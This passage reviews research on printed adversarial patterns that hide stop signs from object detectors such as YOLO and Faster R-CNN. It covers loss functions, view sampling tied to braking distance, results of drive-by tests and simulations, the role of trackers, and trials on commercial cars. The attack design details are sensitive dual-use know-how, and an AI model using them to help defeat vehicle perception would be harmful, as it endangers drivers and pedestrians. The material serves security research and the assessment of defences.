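where φ(b) is the stop-sign score of a box and N is the number of frames. In words, it is the highest stop-sign score in each frame, averaged over the frames. Box positions and the scores of other classes no longer count, which corrects the July attack that had tried to push every output towards zero.

A tiny change could hide the sign in a single fixed picture, but a pattern that had to work in all the frames needed heavy, obvious changes. Penalising the pattern for looking unlike a real sign altered it without making it subtle. When three such patterns were digitally pasted into video, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 12 of 260 altered frames, compared with all 260 unaltered ones.

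Printing cost them much of this. The group stuck each pattern on a real sign 30 inches wide and filmed it while driving past, with an ordinary stop sign nearby for comparison. Only the third and most extreme pattern worked well, and its success depended on distance. The counts below add up the group's figures for a dark and a bright print of it, against two backgrounds:

| Distance | Extreme sign detected | Ordinary sign detected |
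|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 frames (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |
| All | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

The background mattered about as much. Against trees, Faster R-CNN found the extreme sign in 13 of 77 frames and the ordinary one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the extreme sign in 65 of 132 frames and the ordinary one in 80 of 128, a much smaller gap. The group suggested that the extreme sign may have stood out poorly against the trees, and Chen and colleagues objected that even a person would have found it hard to see there. Poor contrast may be part of the explanation, but the detector found the ordinary sign against the same trees in nearly every frame.

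The ordinary sign is also a flawed control because it was only 20 inches wide, which makes the other two patterns look weaker than they were. Against trees, Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in 80 of 81 frames and the first of these patterns in 58. Against the sky, it detected the small ordinary sign in only 29 of 106 frames, so the pattern seems to have no effect in the totals (121 of 185 frames, compared with 109 of 187 for the ordinary sign). The detector missed the extreme sign more often than the ordinary one even though the extreme sign was larger, so the true effect is probably bigger than the table suggests.

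Lu and colleagues also tried to confine the pattern to a small region, as a vandal with a sticker would have to. They ran the optimisation for very many steps and allowed extreme colours, but even when applied digitally, the stickers only sometimes hid a distant sign and never hid a near one.

They then tested two simple defences. One shrinks each frame to half its resolution and enlarges it again, and the other smooths out fine detail. Both restored every detection against tiny perturbations made for a single picture. Neither helped against the extreme printed sign, which Faster R-CNN found in 72 and 85 of the 209 frames with the two defences, and in 78 without them. The group hypothesised that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which any disturbance upsets, while the large patterns work more like ordinary visual features that the network recognises. This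 fits the pixel arithmetic for distant signs, because halving the resolution has roughly the same effect on a picture as doubling the distance, and coarse shapes survive both.

Lu and colleagues concluded from the size of the patterns they needed that the box prediction step "acts as a form of natural defense". Their own results give this little support. A tiny change hid a sign in a single picture despite box prediction. The patterns had to be large because they had to work across many views, and Athalye's group had met the same requirement with classifiers, which predict no boxes. Showing that box prediction adds something would require optimising patterns over the same views against a classifier and a detector, then comparing their size. The stickers may also have failed because of how they were optimised, and another group soon gave reason to think so.

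### Posters and stickers against YOLO v2

Later that December, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, reported that two printed bars on a real stop sign hid it from YOLO v2. In their video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, which they thought would be too late for a car to brake. The note gave no frame counts and did not reveal the algorithm. Both followed in 2018, when Eykholt and colleagues published the adaptation of their earlier classifier attack, Robust Physical Perturbations. The pattern δ now minimises

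λ · TV(M·δ) + NPS + average over views i of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ))

The mask M, the printability score NPS and the alignment function Tᵢ are the same as before. The loss J, the views and the smoothness term TV are new.

For J, the researchers take the highest stop-sign probability that YOLO assigns to any of its 1,805 boxes:

J(x) = max P(s, b, "stop sign"), over all grid cells s and boxes b

Suppose three boxes on the sign score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The optimisation lowers the 0.8 until it drops below 0.7, then lowers the second box's score, which is now the maximum. It can stop once the top score is below the detection threshold, because every other score is then below it too. This suppresses the runner-up boxes that non-maximum suppression would otherwise let through. The loss is nearly the same as the one the Illinois group had used against Faster R-CNN.

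The group used synthetic views this time, although it had argued in its classifier work that simulation alone may miss subtle physical effects. In each round of the optimisation, it randomly positioned and rotated the sign in a scene. This was simpler than fitting the stickers onto photographs, and it made the pattern depend less on where the sign appeared.

TV stands for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 7, because neighbours differ seven times. The row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The old penalty, which measures only how much each pixel changes, is the same for both rows. Patterns made with that penalty were speckled and worked less well as the distance grew. The total variation penalty favours broad patches of colour, which a camera can still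 resolve from further away.

The researchers printed a full-size poster to cover the sign and, separately, the two bars. They filmed each indoors and outdoors, starting 30 feet (9 m) away, and ran YOLO v2 and then Faster R-CNN on the videos. The table gives the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign:

| | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
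| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The lack of a miss count for an ordinary sign matters more for Faster R-CNN than for YOLO. YOLO probably missed few ordinary signs, since the sign was never more than 9 m away and the detection threshold was only 0.1. Faster R-CNN's threshold was 0.8, so a stop sign detected with a confidence of 0.75 counted as a success for the attack, and the miss rate of 18.9 per cent may mean that the stickers did very little. The threshold is a less likely explanation for the 85.9 per cent miss rate with the indoor poster, which is notable because the researchers had never used Faster R-CNN to make the pattern. The frame totals for the two detectors also differ, although the researchers said they had run the same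 videos through both.

YOLO detected the stickered sign very often when the sign began to leave the frame and one of the sticker bars was no longer visible. The poster avoided this problem because some part of its pattern was always in view. The attack also failed in poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles, because the camera then recorded only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering. Eykholt and colleagues speculated that an attacker would have to target those features instead, for example by attaching something to the rim to change the outline.

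These videos also did not directly test the Illinois claim, which was about a camera in a moving car, because Eykholt's group left moving vehicles to later work.

### ShapeShifter

In the spring of 2018 a group from Georgia Tech and Intel supplied the drive. ShapeShifter, the attack by Chen and colleagues, applies EOT to the labels that Faster R-CNN gives its region proposals. If m proposals remain for an image, the attack minimises

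E[(1/m) Σᵢ Lᵢ(t(x′), y*)] + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

where Lᵢ measures how far the label of proposal i is from the target y*. The average E runs over random transformations of the sign and random background photographs, and c sets how strongly the attack must keep to the look of a real stop sign. Where Eykholt's loss follows the single highest stop-sign score, this one tries to put the false label into every proposal at once.

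Non-maximum suppression makes the pattern hard to optimise because it either deletes a proposal or keeps it. A slight change to a pixel usually doesn't affect that decision and occasionally flips it, so there is no useful gradient. Chen's group used an approximation. At each step, the software runs the first stage normally and treats the remaining proposals as fixed while it computes the gradient for the labels. Then it changes the pattern slightly and runs the first stage again. The gradient ignores the pattern's influence on where the proposals lie, but the group found that the method worked well enough.

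It made one sign that Faster R-CNN should take for a person, one for a sports ball, and an untargeted one for which any wrong answer would do. Each came in a strong version and a less conspicuous one with a higher c. The group photographed the prints indoors from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away, at angles of up to 60 degrees:

| Sign | Strong: target label given | Strong: stop sign not reported | Weaker: stop sign not reported |
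|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 87% | 93% | 13% |
| Sports ball | 40% | 93% | 53% |
| Untargeted | n/a | 73% | 53% |

In this table, "not reported" means that "stop sign" was not the highest-scoring label. All three strong signs failed at 60 degrees, as one would expect of EOT, because the simulated views did not include that angle.

The 87 per cent targeted success rate depends on the lowered threshold of 0.3. A lower threshold makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to pass one off as a person, because weak "person" detections count. In four of the 13 successful positions, the confidence was below the default threshold of 0.5. With the default, the targeted success rate would have been 9 of 15, or 60 per cent, and the stop sign would have been just as well hidden.

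For the road test, the group set up each strong sign beside a purchased one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 m) away at 5 to 15 mph, filming through the windscreen. It then ran the detector on every frame:

| Sign | Frames | Stop sign | False label | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 (person) | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 (sports ball, once with an apple as well) | 284 |
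| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 (bird) | 361 |

Faster R-CNN detected the purchased sign in every frame of all three videos, but detected the altered signs in only one frame out of 1,217. This is the clearest result of the early work on physical attacks because the purchased sign served as a control in the same picture, and the moving camera recorded the signs from both far away and close up. A year earlier, the Illinois group had done a similar drive with patterns optimised for a single view, and YOLO had rarely been wrong.

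There is less evidence here than the number of frames suggests, though. Consecutive frames at 24 per second are almost identical, and the group reported only one drive per sign, all at one site. Results can also vary a lot between tests. The untargeted sign was the weakest of the strong signs indoors, where Faster R-CNN still reported a stop sign from 4 of 15 positions, but the detector never reported one during the drive.

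Finally, Chen's group ran the indoor photographs of the strong signs through eight detectors from a public collection, one with the attacked architecture and seven others. The table shows in how many of the 15 photographs each detector reported a stop sign anywhere in the image with confidence above 0.3. The second part of each detector's name is the name of the network that extracts the image features. SSD is a single-pass detector like YOLO, and R-FCN is a two-stage design related to Faster R-CNN.

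| Detector | Person | Sports ball | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-V2 (attacked) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-V2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD, MobileNet-V2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| SSD, Inception-V2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

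The seven new detectors found the untargeted sign in 102 of 105 photographs, the sports-ball sign in 75 and the person sign in 60. The untargeted sign, which had gone undetected most often on the road, was therefore almost useless against these detectors. Chen and colleagues thought this was unsurprising, since iterated attacks on classifiers also tend to transfer badly.

The person sign did better than their summary suggests. SSD with MobileNet-V2 detected it in only 2 photographs, and R-FCN in 4. Both detected the untargeted sign in all 15 photographs taken from the same positions, so distance and angle cannot explain the misses. The successes follow no obvious pattern. SSD with MobileNet-V2, a single-pass detector with a different feature network from the attacked model, was fooled more often than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. SSD with Inception-V2, which uses the same type of feature network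 as the attacked model, mostly resisted the attack.

### How far the results reach

All these attackers had full access to the detector they optimised against, and all the detectors were general-purpose models. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out that the tests concern the stop-sign class of a generic detector. None of the attacks targeted a system built to recognise traffic signs, which has to tell many kinds of sign apart. Chen and colleagues made a similar concession when they asked why a safety-critical system would need to detect sports balls.

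The patterns were also easy to see. Chen's group expected that people would notice them and that a trained observer might guess their purpose, but that nobody would mistake the signs for anything but stop signs. When the group made the patterns less conspicuous, the person sign almost entirely stopped working. The method also took skill and patience. In *Talk Proposal* (2019), ShapeShifter's developers recalled a "non-trivial amount of iteration" between designing, printing and testing a sign, because their simulated views did not match the real ones closely enough.

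Eykholt's videos started only 9 m from the sign. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) cites a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h on a dry road. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car can stop within 9 m only if it is travelling at about 40 km/h or less. A faster car would need to detect the sign from farther away, and the videos don't cover those distances.

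Zhao's group set out to extend the range. Its hiding attack minimises

α · C + β · p + c / D

where C is the box confidence and p the stop-sign probability. D is the difference between the features that an ordinary and an altered sign produce inside the network, before it has decided on any box or label. Making D large disturbs the detector's processing early on, and the group credited this with a 7 per cent gain in distance and angle. It also collected realistic backgrounds from the internet, on the view that detectors learn what usually surrounds an object. Over distances of 1 to 25 m and angles of up to 60 degrees, the attacks succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time against YOLO v3 outdoors and 78 per cent against Faster R-CNN. The short range and the trouble with steep angles in the earlier tests were thus largely limits of the methods.

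*SoK* (2022) later rebuilt ShapeShifter, Eykholt's attack and Zhao's in a driving simulator and obtained frame-by-frame success rates very similar to the published ones, with ShapeShifter hiding the sign in more than 90 per cent of frames within 10 m. This is good evidence that the results do not depend on one laboratory's camera or test site. *REAP* (Hingun, 2022) places adversarial patches on more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. It finds that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed, and that success in simpler digital simulations does not predict success under these conditions. The two results are compatible because a few signs carefully designed by experts can work reliably even though a typical patch on a typical sign does much worse.

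### Which of the 2017 arguments survived

A moving camera defeated patterns made for one view, but ShapeShifter's drive-by tests show that it does not defeat every printed pattern. The more views a pattern has to cover, though, the more conspicuous it must be. The results from Athalye's classifiers, the Illinois group's signs and ShapeShifter's two strengths of print all support this.

How well a majority vote over recent frames works depends on the attack. In the ShapeShifter videos, no run of nine frames could have given the stop sign a majority. But the detector found the extreme Illinois sign in 81 per cent of near frames, and Eykholt's stickers failed as the sign left the picture, so a vote taken late enough would often have recovered the sign. Whether that is soon enough depends on the car's speed. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated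 car used no vote or memory and braked whenever its detector reported a stop sign with enough confidence. It stopped at an ordinary sign but drove past an altered one.

Lu and colleagues gave several reasons in October 2017 for expecting detectors to be harder targets. Their point about inexact boxes is now much weaker, because ShapeShifter optimises over all the shifted and resized proposals that the detector produces, so the shifts become one more kind of view to average over. Low resolution also cannot be the reason the classifier attacks worked, because patterns now fool detectors on full video frames. The point about a sign's surroundings still partly holds. Background made a large difference in the December test, and both Eykholt's and Zhao's groups had to vary it to get robust patterns. But the surroundings are clearly not decisive, because YOLO also reported stop signs on a cupboard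 and an office wall, where nothing nearby suggests one.

The Illinois researchers had also found it puzzling that a network's errors could be consistent across a range of angles and distances. The turtle and the road signs show that they can, but none of these papers explains why.

Their narrowest claim has held up best. It was that fooling one model is weak evidence that the same attack will fool another, and they made it about signs designed for a classifier and shown to a detector. ShapeShifter's transfer figures extend it to pairs of detectors, even to versions of Faster R-CNN that differ only in their feature-extraction network.

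## The middle position: the detector can be fooled, the vehicle much less often

Printed stop signs had fooled detectors by the end of 2018, but a car might still have stopped at them, because driving software may need only a few detections to stop. On this middle view, the published success rates count the frames in which the detector missed the sign, so they don't measure how often a car would fail to stop and risk an accident.

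Most of the evidence comes from a group at the University of California, Irvine, which tested earlier attacks in a driving simulation and later tried published attacks on commercial cars.

### Between the detector and the brakes

A detector processes each frame separately. A tracker links its boxes from one frame to the next, so that the rest of the software deals with one stop sign instead of dozens of separate detections. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used a tracker built on a Kalman filter, which predicts where a known object should appear in the next frame and corrects the prediction when the detector reports a box nearby.

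The tracker adds an object to its list after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops it after the detector has missed it in R consecutive frames. Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, uses H = 4 and R = 6. At 20 frames per second, it adds a sign after 0.2 seconds of detections and drops it after 0.3 seconds of misses. One research tracker uses R = 40, so it keeps a sign for two seconds after the detector loses it.

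Requiring several detections in a row protects the car from false alarms, but it also helps an attacker who wants to hide a sign. With Apollo's settings, a sign that the detector finds in every fifth frame never gets onto the list. Tolerating misses has the opposite effect. If the detector finds the sign in four consecutive frames and then only in every sixth, the tracker never drops it, even though the detector misses it in 83 per cent of those later frames.

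The planner sets the car's path and speed, and plans a stop for any stop sign on the list. A controller then brakes the car to follow the plan. A car travelling at speed v and braking at deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. With hard braking at 6 m/s², that is about 10 m from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. Detections closer than this come too late, but at these speeds a car that first detects the sign at 30 m can still stop, even if it missed the sign at 40 m. A hiding attack therefore has to keep the sign off the tracker's list until the car is too close to stop.

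### Earlier attacks in a driving simulation

Wang and colleagues tested three hiding attacks: Eykholt's stickers on YOLO v2, Zhao's pattern on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, and a newer pattern from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) on YOLO v3 and YOLO v5. None of the original code was available, so Wang's group rebuilt two of the attacks and printed sign images that Zhao's group supplied. Its version of Eykholt's stickers hid the sign in 61.0 per cent of frames in the original outdoor set-up, close to the published 63.5 per cent.

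The group then combined real film with simulated driving. It set the printed signs at the roadside and filmed them along the driving direction from 45 m to 4 m, in nine distance bands with at least 400 frames each. It ran the detector on the film to measure the detection rate in each band. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign in a virtual San Francisco, and the software randomly deleted detections to match the rate measured for the car's current distance. The car used the Kalman tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The group ran the simulation ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

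None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at speeds where it reliably stopped for an ordinary sign. The car seems not to have stopped reliably for an ordinary sign at 30 or 35 mph with YOLO v2, or at 35 mph with YOLO v3, so the result doesn't cover those speeds.

The detection rates for YOLO v5 show why. The last column is for a pattern that Wang's group later designed in response.

| Distance | Ordinary sign found | Jia's pattern found | Redesigned pattern found |
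|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |

Jia's pattern delayed detection by perhaps 5 to 10 m. But a car traveling at 35 mph has to start braking 20 m from the sign, and by then YOLO v5 was detecting it in nearly nine out of ten frames.

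The averages across all distances make the attacks look much stronger than this. YOLO v2 missed the sign with Eykholt's stickers in 71.2 per cent of frames, averaged over the nine distance bands. But it also missed an ordinary sign in 66.4 per cent, and could not find one at all beyond 20 m. The stickers therefore added about five percentage points, all of them within 10 m, where even a car doing 25 mph can no longer stop. For Jia's pattern and YOLO v5, the averages are 41 per cent with the pattern and 26 per cent without it.

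So the absence of violations is weaker evidence about driving software than it may seem. The tracker seldom had to compensate for the detector missing the sign, because the detector was hardly fooled in the stretch that mattered. Zhao's pattern had no effect on Faster R-CNN within 40 m. Wang and colleagues suspected this was because their copy of the detector differed too much from the one Zhao had attacked.

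The result also depends on hard braking. When the group repeated the test of Jia's pattern at 35 mph with a gentler deceleration of 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 per cent with those of Autoware.AI, another driving system. But gentle braking from 35 mph takes 36 m, and at that distance YOLO v5 finds even an ordinary sign in only about a quarter of frames. The group does not report how often the car runs an ordinary sign under gentle braking, so some of these failures may not be due to the attack.

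### A pattern designed around the braking distance

The redesign, which the group called SysAdv, leaves the attack's loss function alone and changes only the views over which the pattern is optimised.

One change is to how large the sign appears in those views. Earlier attacks drew the size evenly from a range. On a real approach, the sign's width in pixels is s = Lf/D, where L is its true width, f the camera's focal length in pixels and D the distance. At constant speed, D shrinks steadily, so the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s². With the camera from the earlier distance table, a stop sign grows from 19 to 38 pixels between 40 and 20 m, and from 38 to 76 pixels between 20 and 10 m. A car records twice as many frames in the first stretch as in the second, but sampling sizes evenly gives the first stretch half as many views as the second. Jia's software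 favoured large signs even more. In four out of five training views, it made the sign between 10 and 50 per cent as wide as the whole picture, but with that camera a stop sign looks that large only within about 6 m.

The other change limits the range to distances between the braking distance and the distance at which the detector just begins to find an ordinary sign. A narrower range also makes the optimisation easier. In a purely simulated test on YOLO v2, a pattern optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 68 per cent of frames between 10 and 15 m, while one optimised for 30 to 416 pixels never hid it there.

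The group printed and filmed the new patterns as before. The table gives the share of ten simulated runs in which the car ran the sign:

| Detector and attack | Speed | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, Eykholt's | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, Jia's | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, Jia's | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, Jia's | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5, Jia's | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
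| YOLO v5, Jia's | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose from 0 to 72 per cent. Correcting the sizes alone would have raised it to 20 per cent, and limiting the range alone to 28 per cent. The rates at 25 mph are low because the patterns still work badly close up. A slow car can wait until it is 10 m away before it brakes, and by then YOLO v5 finds the redesigned sign in almost every frame. The 10 per cent in the table required an additional smoothness penalty like the one Eykholt's group had used.

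These numbers weaken any general claim that tracking and planning protect a car. With the same tracker and planner, the car stopped at every sign with the original patterns but drove past most signs with the new ones. An earlier attack on the detection of people, which used a patterned T-shirt, caused collisions even without the redesign. In the same simulator, it led the car to hit a pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs on average, and the redesign raised this to 82 per cent. The group reports no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

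Wang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. The attacker had full access to the detector, the driving was simulated, and they tested no commercial system. The car also did not compare the camera's detections with those of a laser scanner (lidar), which they mention as a possible safeguard.

### What a 90 per cent miss rate is worth

How much a missed frame matters depends on the rule that turns frames into a decision. Suppose a car sees an altered sign in 20 frames before it has to brake, and the detector misses it in each frame with a probability of 90 per cent. It will find the sign in two frames on average. A majority vote of the kind the Illinois group had in mind would discard those two detections and lose the sign. A car that acts on any single detection loses the sign only if the detector misses it 20 times running. If the frames are independent, like separate throws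 of a die, the probability of that is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

or 12 per cent. The next table gives the chance that the sign escapes under three rules, again with 20 independent frames:

| Miss rate per frame | One detection is enough | Four in a row needed | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.01% | 52% | 59% |
| 90% | 12% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

An attack that fools the detector in 90 per cent of frames can thus be nearly useless or nearly certain to work against the vehicle, depending on a line or two of the car's software.

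Frames are not independent, however. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same picture, with the same glare and nearly the same angle, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose the 20 frames amount to four independent views of five near-identical frames each. The chance that the detector misses the sign in every frame is then 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. If the attack works in either all 20 frames or none, depending on the light that day, the chance is 90 per cent.

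The miss rate typically falls as the car approaches. An average of 90 per cent may therefore consist of 18 distant frames in which the detector always misses the sign and two nearer ones in which it always finds it, so that the sign never escapes detection. The same average is compatible with any escape rate from 0 to 90 per cent, and the figure of 12 per cent assumes that misses in different frames are independent. To find the true escape rate, researchers have to count how many whole approaches pass without a single detection.

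The same problem affects the Irvine simulation, which deleted detections at random and so treated the frames within each distance band as independent. In reality, both misses and detections come in runs. Runs of misses would make the tracker more likely to lose a sign it already had, while runs of detections would make it more likely to accept a new one. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

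### Four commercial cars

In the follow-up, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the Irvine group tested published attacks on the sign recognition of four commercial cars. These were black-box systems, so patterns developed on other models had to transfer to them. Two of the 30 combinations tested succeeded. Both involved a stop sign and the same car, and both worked every time. No attack worked on the other three cars.

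The group drove each combination three times at 5 mph. Three runs can reveal an attack that nearly always works, but can easily miss one that works only sometimes. An attack that succeeds on a third of drives, on average, will fail all three times in 30 per cent of such tests. A one-in-three success rate would be more than enough for an attacker who leaves a sign at a busy junction.

The group explains the failures mainly by spatial memorization, in which the car stores a detected sign until it has driven a certain distance. A tracker like Apollo's instead drops a sign a few frames after detection fails. With spatial memorization, a pattern that starts hiding the sign at 15 m has no effect if the car already detected it at 25 m.

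In the simulation, YOLO v5 detected the sign with the redesigned pattern in 6.6 per cent of frames between 25 and 20 m. At 35 mph and 20 frames per second, a car takes about six frames over that distance. If detections were independent from frame to frame, YOLO v5 would detect the sign at least once before the braking point on about 35 per cent of approaches. A car that stored a single detection and braked for it would stop on those approaches, but the simulated car needed several detections in a row and did not stop on any approach.

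Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the four cars showed no evidence of it and still resisted every attack. Its detector may have differed too much from the ones the patterns were made to fool. The same may be true of the cars that do have a memory. An attack that doesn't fool a car's detector in any frame fails with or without memory, so a test that records only whether the car recognised a sign cannot show whether memory or a difference in detectors protected it.

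The low speed probably also helped the cars detect the sign. At 20 frames per second, a car covers the last 30 m in 268 frames at 5 mph and in 38 frames at 35 mph. If a pattern hides the sign in 98 per cent of frames and one detection is enough, the car misses the sign on 46 per cent of approaches at 35 mph and on fewer than 1 per cent at 5 mph. This again assumes independent frames. A slow car's frames resemble one another even more closely, so the real difference is smaller, but a pattern that fails at 5 mph could still work at normal speed.

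### Why memory makes hiding harder than creation

To take memory into account, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* divides the approach into n segments and measures the attack's success rate in each, p₁ to pₙ. A hiding attack must succeed in all of them, because one detection anywhere puts the sign into memory. Its success rate for the whole approach is therefore

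p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A creation attack needs to succeed only once, since the car then remembers a sign that does not exist. It fails only if it fails in every segment, so its success rate is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With five segments and a 50 per cent success rate in each, hiding succeeds on 3.1 per cent of approaches and creation on 96.9 per cent. These figures are calculated rather than measured on a car, and the gap between them widens with more segments.

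Both formulas multiply probabilities and so assume that the segments are independent. If the attack works either in all five segments or in none, hiding and creation both succeed on 50 per cent of approaches and the gap disappears. But if their segment rates are equal, hiding is never easier than creation, however the segments depend on each other. Hiding has to work in every segment, so it can't succeed more often than it does in its worst one, while creation has to work in only one segment, so it succeeds at least as often as it does in its best.

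In practice, creation usually works in fewer frames than hiding. On a drive at 20 to 30 km/h, Jia and colleagues hid a speed limit sign from their YOLO v5 in 96.5 per cent of frames, while a pattern meant to look like a speed limit sign worked in 60.5 per cent. If the vehicle remembered each sign it detected, hiding would have to work throughout the approach, while creation would have to work only once. With these rates in each of five independent segments, hiding would then succeed on 84 per cent of approaches and creation on 99 per cent.

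Hiding an object is therefore the harder attack against a car that keeps tracking objects long after it last detected them. The number of boxes YOLO produces had suggested the same, but for a different reason.

### Reports of success on production cars

Other groups have reported more success attacking real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. It reported that printed speed limit signs, altered without access to the system's internals, consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions.

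Jia's group tested its patterns on a new 2021-model car of an unnamed make, whose software recognised only speed limits and displayed them after the car had passed the sign. The display showed 40 km/h after an ordinary sign, but not after a sign with the hiding pattern or one with a pattern meant to produce a wrong label. The group had made both patterns on its own YOLO v5, so they also worked on a system it knew nothing about.

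*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports, however, that the group tried each attack on the car only once. Two single trials show that such a failure can happen, but they don't give a success rate, and the test with an ordinary sign doesn't rule out that the display also failed occasionally without an attack. The test also covered only the display, and a missing number on a dashboard matters less when a person is driving than when software sets the speed.

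On the road, the group's own YOLO v5 missed the hidden sign in 96.5 per cent of 824 frames, but found it in the other 29 or so. If the car's detector also found the sign in a few frames, the result suggests that the car needed several detections before it stored a limit. Alternatively, the car's detector may have been even easier to fool and never found the sign.

Jia's figures also differ greatly from those of Wang's group at Irvine, which rebuilt the same attack for stop signs and found that it hid the sign from YOLO v5 in only about 13 per cent of frames between 4 and 30 m. The targets were different. Jia and colleagues had trained their YOLO v5 on 50 kinds of traffic sign and made the pattern with their own software. The attack may be weaker against stop signs, or the reconstruction may have been weaker than the original. In simulation, the rebuilt pattern did not make a car run a stop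 sign, but we cannot infer from this what Jia's own printed signs would have done.

A newer test fits the prediction about creation. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used text-to-image generation, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to produce patterns that a car should mistake for traffic signs. On two commercial sign-recognition systems, with ten runs per scenario, the patterns succeeded 97 per cent of the time overall. Like the Irvine group, the researchers cleared the car's spatial memory between runs so that a false sign from one run could not count as a success in the next. The test had more repetitions than the earlier car tests but still covered only two systems. It suggests that commercial cars are much less resistant to false signs than to attacks that hide real ones, and that the middle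 position's "much less often" applies mainly to hiding.

### Why not knock the sign over?

Another objection is that attackers would have little reason to use an adversarial sign even if it worked. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out that someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Goodfellow, who had helped introduce the gradient-sign attack, was a co-author. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle, at every distance and in any light, whereas an adversarial sign takes expertise and may fail on the detector in the car.

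The paper mainly criticised research on defences, much of which assumes that an attacker may make only tiny changes to an image. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example. They added that carmakers have to deal with missing or misleading signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. They doubted that making a detector resist tiny changes would be an improvement if it then recognised ordinary signs less well.

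Spatial memorization strengthens this objection. If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, an attacker has to keep the sign hidden until the car reaches the braking point. This is very hard to do with a printed pattern, but an attacker can do it easily by covering the sign with a bag.

The best reply builds on a concession by Gilmer and colleagues that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. A fallen stop sign endangers every driver, so people will notice it and the authorities will put it back up. People can still read a stop sign with an odd pattern on it, so they keep stopping and may see no reason to report it. It could stay in place for weeks and affect only cars with a vulnerable detector. The pattern can be visible as long as people take it for graffiti or wear, but many of the patterns that worked best on the road were far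 more conspicuous.

The objection is weaker against creation attacks. Someone could put up a real stop sign where none belongs, but human drivers would see it too and somebody would remove it. An attacker has no equally simple substitute for a pattern that only software takes for a sign. Safeguards against missing signs may not help against creation attacks. A map of every stop sign would protect a car whether a sign was covered with a bag or hidden by a pattern, but the car cannot ignore every sign that is missing from the map, because road crews put up real temporary ones.

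## Does the structure of a detector protect it? Evidence from digital attacks

A detector may resist a printed adversarial sign because printing, distance and the camera spoil the pattern, or because the detector evaluates so many overlapping boxes that it is hard to fool. Tests with printed signs cannot distinguish these explanations. A digital attack removes the first one, because the attacker changes the pixel values directly and every change reaches the model exactly as computed. If the detector still finds the objects, either its structure protects it or the attack was weak. If it misses them, its structure alone is not enough to protect it, and the failures of printed patterns need another explanation.

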